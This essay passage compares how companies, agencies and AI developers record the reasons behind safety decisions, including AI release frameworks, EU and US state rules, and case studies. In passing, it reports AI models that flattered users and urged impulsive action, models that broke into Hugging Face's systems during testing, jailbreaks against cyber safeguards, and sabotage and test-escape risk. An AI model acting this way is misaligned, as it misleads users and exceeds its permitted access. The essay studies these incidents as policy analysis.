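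MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result should not surprise anyone after the Ford Pinto. The public was outraged to learn that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 safety change to each car. Jurors in Viscusi's study may have been reacting to a company weighing a death against a few dollars, and not to written reasons as such. The manager's entry about the valve does not put a price on anyone's life, but it shows that an engineer asked for a test and the manager refused, which could look just as bad to a jury.

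In a later experiment that Viscusi describes in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the economic analysis at trial. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages and were less inclined to consider any risk at all unacceptable. A company that expects to face a judge or an expert regulator may therefore have less to fear from recording its reasons candidly.

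These participants answered individually, whereas real jurors deliberate together. They also all knew that an accident had happened, so hindsight bias probably affected their answers. The experiments compared companies that had analysed a risk with companies that had not. A more useful test for safety records would describe the same accident to all jurors but vary whether the company had no record, a bland record or a candid one that included the dissent. Jurors might punish the company with the bland record most if the plaintiff's lawyer could show what it had left out.

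### What General Motors staff avoided writing

General Motors took about ten years to recall millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch. The fault could make a car stall and disable its power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. Insurance Journal (2014) linked the switches to at least 13 deaths. The company's board commissioned the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes in unusual detail how employees behave when they think their words may end up in court.

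A 2008 GM slide presentation taught staff to replace certain words. According to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, "problem" became "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" became "does not perform to design". Some employees also stopped taking notes at critical safety meetings. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that they believed the company's lawyers did not want notes taken. Valukas called this an "urban myth" because employees repeated the instruction to each other, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had issued it.

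The slides cannot fully explain the habit, because it began before them. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a draft service bulletin said the cars could "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and the car safety regulator in December 2005, more than two years before the presentation, omitted the word. The omission mattered because, as Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group the Center for Auto Safety, pointed out, stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls across the industry between 1966 and 2013.

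This shows that staff thought candid writing created a large liability, but not that they were right or that vague wording saved the company money. They may well have overestimated the liability, since an employee who writes "defect" risks personal blame, while customers and shareholders get most of the benefit of a better decision. Nobody seems to have counted the harm done by not keeping notes. Investigators struggled to establish who had decided what, so anyone who had argued for an earlier recall could not easily prove it.

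Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, one of General Motors' law firms. Ditlow, whom Nader quotes in Time magazine, called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" that accepted the company's story of incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers. Still, the findings about notes and vocabulary embarrassed General Motors, which was paying for the report, so they are easier to believe than the report's conclusions about who was to blame.

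### Privilege and deleted messages

Valukas's report to the General Motors board was marked as protected by attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers from an opponent in a lawsuit. The company released it anyway. Most companies in its position could have kept such a report private, and the public would then know much less about the missing notes.

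Privilege lets a company write candidly at less risk. The manager could send the 07:30 entry to a lawyer with a request for legal advice, which might keep the discussion out of court. In US law the privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so the plant would still have to disclose the leak rate if asked. The reasoning would be hidden, including the engineer's objection and the manager's reply. That reduces L, but probably V as well. The crew on the next shift can't act on a threshold of 1 litre a minute if it's in a lawyer's file, and people who want to preserve the privilege have a reason not to share that file.

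Deleting records is more dangerous for a company than never writing them. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which were set to delete themselves after 24 hours. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but this duty covers only records that exist, so it did not apply to the notes that General Motors employees never took.

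### Rules that reward a full explanation at the time

US agencies, by contrast, have a legal incentive to write their reasons down. When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the agency must defend it with the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule dates from a 1943 case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, and Lawfare describes it as giving the agency one chance to justify its decision.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule that an agency must defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time. In 2017, the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, had decided to end DACA, a programme that let some immigrants who had arrived as children stay in the country. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons. The Court explained that an agency whose original reasons are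 inadequate can either explain more fully what it was thinking at the time or make a new decision with new reasons. Nielsen had chosen to leave the 2017 decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. The Court found that most of hers were new and disregarded them as "post hoc rationalization".

Four of the nine justices disagreed with the result. According to LexisNexis (2020), Justice Kavanaugh thought the memo amplified the original explanation rather than replacing it. The two are hard to tell apart, and the same question arises with the valve. "The supplier confirms that such valves tolerate small leaks" could be a fuller statement of Monday's reasoning or a new reason added on Tuesday. A court or an inspector can tell which more easily if the first record was specific.

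The rule does not stop an agency from eventually doing what it wanted. Notice & Comment's *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law* points out that everyone in the case agreed the department could end the programme if it did so properly. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the doctrine would keep much force once the department had responded to the judgment. But deciding again at least takes time and requires a new signature.

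An agency that leaves out a reason may not be able to use it later. Leaving out a doubt carries much less risk, and admitting one gives opponents something to quote. Agencies will therefore probably record every supporting argument and little else. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. A year before the DACA decision, the Court concluded that the reason officials gave at the time for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext.

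The rule would probably not have helped at Davis-Besse either. US courts tend to reject belated explanations like the NRC's assessment, but they normally presume that they cannot review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action, and dropping a shutdown order looks very much like such a choice.

US auditors instead have a deadline for assembling the final file, counted from the day they issue their report on a company's accounts. In 2024 the US audit regulator decided to cut it from 45 days to 14. After the deadline, auditors may not remove anything from the file. They can add a document, but must record the date, who added it and why. The deadline works because an audit has an obvious end point, the day of the report. A plant would have to choose an end point, and the moment the manager announces the decision seems the natural choice.

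US aviation reduces the legal risk of reporting safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others can report an unsafe event or a mistake to NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days and did not break the rules deliberately, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. In the model, this lowers L for the individual, and people have filed a very large number of reports. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Excluding accidents is understandable, because crash victims have a claim to the evidence. But a manager who writes down why a risky valve can stay in service is worried about liability after an accident, and a scheme like this would not protect them from it.

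### What regulators stand to lose

Regulators have their own stake in written reasons, because they must write them too and they bear some of the burden when operators write more.

The most obvious drawback of written reasons is the time they take. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that about 30 experts from the US Department of Energy, and about a dozen on loan from the NRC, were reviewing 11 reactor designs from 10 companies. If each design produced 100 decision records, each reviewer would have about 26 to read in addition to the safety analyses. A regulator in that position may prefer a short file it can finish to a candid one that raises questions. An overworked regulator also has a reason to set high thresholds for requiring written reasons, just as procurement officers had a reason to keep contracts below the threshold for a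 justification.

Unlike companies, US agencies rarely pay damages for poor safety judgements, but their officials can face auditors, inspectors general and congressional hearings. If an accident follows a decision, a candid written admission that "the risk may exceed our guidelines" makes those hearings worse for them. A sparse record is also risky, as the NRC found at Davis-Besse when it could not disprove a charge that it had delayed the shutdown to save the owner money. Officials may still prefer a sparse record if they expect to have changed jobs before anyone asks about the decision.

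Regulators also depend on what operators send them. The NRC took one of the two numbers in its Davis-Besse risk estimate from the plant's owner. A regulator that demands candour may get less information if operators start sending everything through their lawyers. A regulator that reads sympathetically gets more, but can start defending the operator's reasoning as its own. The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) brings regulator and operator unusually close. A company negotiates with the department over which requirements apply to its reactor, and their agreement should settle how far the company will supply resources for the department's reviews. This may be sensible when the department is short of specialists, but it would make it harder to tell later whose judgement a written approval contained.

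Outsiders may be able to obtain whatever a public agency writes. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision, but generally not the reasons they adopted. Staff can therefore be frank beforehand while the public sees the final explanation, but the rule can also encourage an agency to keep its doubts in the internal advice.

### Shorter rules for new reactors

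The Department of Energy has removed some written requirements. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of starting them up by 4 July 2026. Over the following months, officials rewrote more than a dozen of the internal orders that govern such reactors. They shared the new orders with the reactor companies but not the public. NPR obtained copies and found that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and reduced record-keeping requirements.

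The orders support this, at least on radiation. The older order, as it appears in the Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 458.1* (2013), had a section listing twelve kinds of records a site must keep. The order that replaces it for the new reactors, the department's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2025), has no such section in its main text or its requirements for contractors.

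Much of the measurement is still required. Companies must monitor releases, show that doses to the public stay below the limit, and document the values they assumed. If a company thinks a requirement is irrelevant to its reactor, it must explain why in writing. The department has also kept separate orders on reporting accidents and other events.

Most of the records that are no longer required were about choices. The older order required a site to document what it did to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the principle that operators should stay below the legal limit whenever they can. The site also had to record the alternatives it considered when choosing the best available technology for treating liquid discharges. The new order drops both duties, so a company no longer has to compare options or record the comparison. A site can still show that it met the dose limit,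 but a reader may never learn whether it could have done better at little cost.

The department also removed the requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. In the valve example, that engineer would be the obvious person to request a full-pressure test and to insist on putting the request in the file.

The department defended the changes to NPR, saying that cutting unnecessary regulation would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety", that the rule about system engineers was an "unnecessary burden", and that it had other processes to ensure safety. Some of this is plausible. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering, because people had often applied it too strictly. But she thought the public should have had a chance to discuss the looser environmental rules. Christopher Hanson, a former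 chairman of the NRC, doubted that shorter orders would simplify reviews, since explicit rules had told companies how to comply. Operators tend to overlook this benefit of clear documentation requirements, which let them know when they have written enough.

Under the new process, a company must also agree on a document with the department before it completes its preliminary design. The document identifies the key safety decisions, the person or process responsible for them, and the methods for analysing hazards. General Motors might have benefited from a similar document. Because the agreement comes early, it is more likely to influence the design than a justification written at the end.

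Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo on 9 January 2026 approving the removal of ALARA and describing the change as highly urgent for the companies in the programme. According to NPR, however, officials had begun taking ALARA out of the new orders as early as August 2025. The memo may record reasons that officials had discussed all along, or it may justify what they had already done. The department added to the confusion by telling NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed".

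The orders became public in February 2026. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) explains that the department announced this in reply to a freedom of information request, although it said it had posted them earlier in the year. Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) reports that in January the department published a proposal to relax worker-safety rules for the same programme, with its reasons and a request for comments. The department had to do this because those rules are federal regulations, whereas it can change its orders internally.

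When officials created the faster process, they wrote down a general reason for it. The standard they approved in August 2025 cites the president's order and the aim of using "the minimum requirements necessary" for safe operation. This reason explains why they wanted shorter rules, but not why a company should no longer have to record the alternatives it rejected.

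## What AI developers must record before a release

The European Union and California were adding record-keeping requirements for AI developers while the US Department of Energy was cutting them for reactor companies. The new rules cover frontier models, roughly the most capable AI models at any given time. The largest developers also follow their own safety policies, which they can change at any time.

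Developers write a lot about risk under these rules, but much of it does not record a decision. Only the EU's rules clearly call for developers to have their reasons for a particular release written down by the time of release, and to show them in full to someone outside the company. Very little in any of the rules deals with disagreement.

### System cards and decision files

A system card is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It usually describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats three new models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that the company's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks.

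The decision file is what the people who approved the release had in front of them, such as draft reports, reviewers' comments and the recommendation they signed. In an invented example, a developer builds a filter to stop a model from helping people make weapons. On Monday, a tester writes in the file:

> The filter stopped 97 of 100 dangerous requests in English. We have not tried other languages. Two of us want another week.

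On Thursday, the company releases the model with a system card stating that the filter stopped 97% of dangerous requests in its tests. The card and the file are both accurate, but only the file shows that the company could have waited and that two testers wanted it to. The company has a fair reason to keep some of this private, since attackers could exploit the languages nobody has tested. It could still show the file to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

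Developers sometimes acknowledge that they keep separate internal and public versions of a report. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was publishing the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In 2024, the company reported that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that an internal report disclosed this. People tend to leave such weaknesses out of documents meant to reassure readers.

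### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The main safety document in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report. It covers how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release.

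Months can pass between a decision and the published reasons for it. Each report covers the models that were publicly available on a "coverage date", up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date is 1 June and the report comes out on 1 July, a model released on 2 June might first appear in the next report, which could come out as late as 1 January. By then, the people writing it would know how seven months of public use had gone.

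Anthropic partly closes this gap by promising a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. Whether a release requires this analysis therefore depends largely on how the company interprets "significantly". It also publishes system cards with new models, but the policy requires Risk Reports to be more thorough.

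Under the policy, if Anthropic starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable given what it has learned since. Hindsight bias will make it hard to judge the decision fairly without a dated note of the original reasons. The policy does not specify what such a note should contain.

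Anthropic's approval process does more to preserve criticism. Its experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff review it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with their comments. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

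William Lucas, the NASA director who saw only Thiokol's signed fax before the Challenger launch, would have learned more from a package like this. But nobody at Anthropic has to answer each criticism in writing, and the board normally receives the package after the decision. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

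Anthropic publishes a redacted version of the report. It must disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full report. If the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information, an outside reviewer must also see the report, with only legally necessary redactions. The Trust can also request an outside review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive too late to affect the decision.

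*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic does commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. The policy sets no minimum period for keeping Risk Reports or the comments on them, and no penalty for losing them.

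Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Readers can work out which rules applied on a given day from its public change log, but a decision file should still name the version its authors used. Otherwise, someone may later judge a March decision by a threshold the company rewrote in May.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has one framework for its own purposes and another to comply with the law. Under the first, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff report on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a release needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

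The framework also commits OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, which is the closest it comes to requiring a decision file. Separating the advice from the final decision lets a reader with access to both see whether management overruled its advisers. The arrangement may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

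OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. This document covers much smaller harms than the company's Preparedness Framework, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk could therefore legally require a written assessment but be too small for the Preparedness Framework to apply.

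For each covered model, OpenAI commits to writing down why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are like the leak limit of 1 litre a minute in the valve example. For the weapons filter, the developer could write that its reasons would no longer hold if anyone found a reliable way to get past the filter in any major language.

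The manager at the plant had promised to shut down if the leak passed the limit, but OpenAI has not promised in advance to withdraw a model if its justification fails. If the company has good grounds to think that this has happened, its framework commits it to assess the risks again and update its report on the model as appropriate, which could lead it to withdraw the model. Leaving the decision open may be sensible, because OpenAI could often fix the problem with a new safeguard. It also means that OpenAI will decide what to do once it has paying customers for the model, and so a strong reason to find a new justification.

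OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exception saves work, but people may keep using the older model long after its replacement is released.

### Google DeepMind's reviews

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Since the third version, from September 2025, the company has promised to review a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The promise also covers large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

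The framework is vague about who signs. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a passage under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the plan for responding to a dangerous capability. The passage names three internal councils as examples. An investigator would need the minutes to find out which council approved a plan and whether all its members agreed.

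### The European Union's model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a record made at the time of the decision. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a covered model on the market, they must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

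The report must justify in detail why the company accepts the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it immediately sends an interim version that includes its reasons. Delaying the test details does little harm, but reasons written three weeks after a release could reflect how the release went.

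The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, while the public may see only a summary. Signatories must keep documents about the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. The Code separately requires them to restrict or withdraw a model, if necessary, when its risks are no longer acceptable. However, it does not require the report to name anyone who opposed the release or to explain how management answered them.

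Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company that quietly rewrote its reasons and then sent them to the AI Office would therefore risk a fine. Losing an internal note is less clearly punishable, unless the company then cannot answer a request.

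### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. In it, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card.

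The law therefore requires a summary of the risk assessment but not the company's reasons for releasing the model. The developer with the untested filter could comply without mentioning the two testers who wanted another week. A developer may also remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

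SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, so California could in principle penalise the company for failing to write the justification it promises there. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically have the same legal force. I suspect this will encourage companies to put modest promises in the enforceable document and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

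A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum in the EU is at least 3%. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

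Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's published summary with the underlying test results, which few outsiders can do now. But auditors can examine only what a company has kept, so developers should start keeping files on releases well before 2028 if they want the first audits to cover those releases.

The table compares the main rules on five questions.

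| Rules | Must the company fix its reasons before release? | Must it record dissent? | Must it state conditions for reversal? | Can an outsider see the original? | Is there a penalty for a missing or altered record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Only for some models | Partly; internal comments go to the board | No | Sometimes, as an external reviewer | None in the policy |
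| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Implied, but no deadline given | No | Partly; when the reasons would fail | Yes, the AI Office for models the EU covers | Only through EU and state law |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, at critical capability levels | Not specified | Not specified | Not as a rule | None in the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No | Partly; when the reasons would fail | Yes, the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
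| California's SB 53 | No; only a summary of the risk assessment | No | No | Not routinely | Up to $1 million for missing or false publications |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | No | Not routinely | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these rules focus on release, but a model can do harm earlier. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

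OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. Researchers had already suggested using safety cases before a model's release, although Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for frontier AI is still at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

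OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Nobody has a formula for how likely a model is to look for a way out of its test environment, comparable to those engineers use to calculate how quickly a leaking valve would empty a tank.

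The word "continuing" matters because a model changes as it trains. An argument that was sound in the first week may fail by the fourth if it relied on the model being unable to do something it has since learned to do. As with a slowly worsening fault at a plant, it helps to set a limit in advance. For example, OpenAI suggests that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

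IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. This would place the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If each manager also had to sign a yes or no and give a reason, the file would show who had doubts.

The managers responsible for a run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would cover both. Those reviews should probably judge how well the managers reasoned, because penalising every incident would give managers a reason to leave their doubts out of the file.

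OpenAI's guidelines are stricter about recording what AI agents do than what managers think. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. This should help investigators and prevent accidental edits. The same storage could hold the safety case and the managers' comments at almost no extra cost.

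The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, which leaves open how often the group will see them.

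In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure that the September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could start by agreeing on a common form for release decisions, with space for rejected options, objections and replies.

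## What the records of AI releases show

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it explained what had happened and acknowledged that it had launched the update even though some of its testers had doubts about it.

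### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". If managers put the question that way at the time, they placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait. Brian Sheron did the same at the NRC when he asked whether anyone thought Davis-Besse was unsafe. OpenAI's managers could instead have asked what might explain the testers' unease and how long it would take to check.

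A week after the launch, OpenAI called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. Both judgements may be right, but they came after the update had failed. Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so notes of what testers said before each one would show whether such warnings were rare or routine.

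OpenAI and its staff also gave several explanations of why the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that well-meant qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that one of the model's designers pointed to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, and that the head of model behaviour said the company had not used feedback from users with enough nuance. By 2 May, OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem, much as a series of small changes made BP's Macondo well more dangerous.

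These explanations of the model could all be partly true, but only the 2 May account explains why OpenAI launched it. That account does not quote the testers, so readers cannot tell how strongly they objected.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It publishes system cards for "big new launches". After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

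### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, is about whether a safety review was required at all. It came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing the model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required. An expert witness on nonprofit boards said that a board could not accept such conduct, but Molo had asked him to assume facts that Molo still had to prove.

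Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch and had made a false claim about the company's legal department, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified more generally that Altman told different people opposite things.

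Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company, and McCauley was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so neither is a neutral source. Altman may also have sincerely misunderstood what the lawyers had told him. A dated note from the legal department stating whether the model needed a review, and why, could have settled most of this.

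### Late reports and precautionary safeguards

Some safety reports appear only after the release they describe. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on the model and its safety, until mid-April. Google said the model was still experimental. It may well have had a full internal file in March, so the late report does not prove that its safety reasons were written late. But by calling the release experimental, Google put off having to explain it publicly. NASA had similarly avoided a formal review of a foam strike by not classifying it as an anomaly.

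OpenAI was more open about a smaller gap when it released GPT-5 that August. It did not repeat its safety tests on a version of the model that uses extra computing power for each answer. It explained in the system card that it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning version a good enough guide, so readers can examine that reason even if they disagree with it.

On 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published its reasons for applying stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but explained that it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. By contrast, managers at Thiokol approved the Challenger launch because they could not prove that the boosters would fail.

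A reason of this kind is also hard to distort in hindsight. If later tests had shown that Claude Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic's explanation would still have been accurate, because the company had said only that it did not know. The precaution was relatively easy to take, though, since Anthropic could apply the safeguards and release the model on the same day. It is less clear what the company would have done if its only option had been to delay the release.

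In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show whether it was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

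The survey has an advantage over minutes because it recorded what each person thought, not just what the group agreed. But it covered only 16 people. If one in six of the company's researchers had disagreed, a random sample of that size would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. The employees also presumably knew what a "yes" would mean for the release. Anthropic conceded that it was becoming difficult to rule out the threshold, and wrote its sabotage risk report anyway.

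### GPT-6 Astra before its release

OpenAI published enough dated material about GPT-6 Astra for outsiders to follow the decision over four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

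A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

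The 7 August announcement resembles the 07:30 entry in the valve example. OpenAI wrote it before finishing testing or setting a public release date, and admitted what it did not know. But as SiliconANGLE noted, the company did not say which of the two conditions Astra might meet. It also did not say what result would settle the question.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and stated that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI declined to give reporters a specific release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but began the rollout two days later.

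On 1 September, OpenAI was also still running a new round of attacks on its own safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports the results. The company had found more jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that people could use to get help developing cyberattacks, and had put countermeasures in place. It is unclear how many of these jailbreaks it found after announcing that the safeguards were sufficient.

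OpenAI may have been ready to delay the release if the last tests had gone badly. But anyone who judged those tests after 1 September had a public statement to defend, and people tend to look for reasons to support a position they have already taken publicly. It would have been better to publish the description of the safeguards first and call the safeguards sufficient only after the results were in.

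### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

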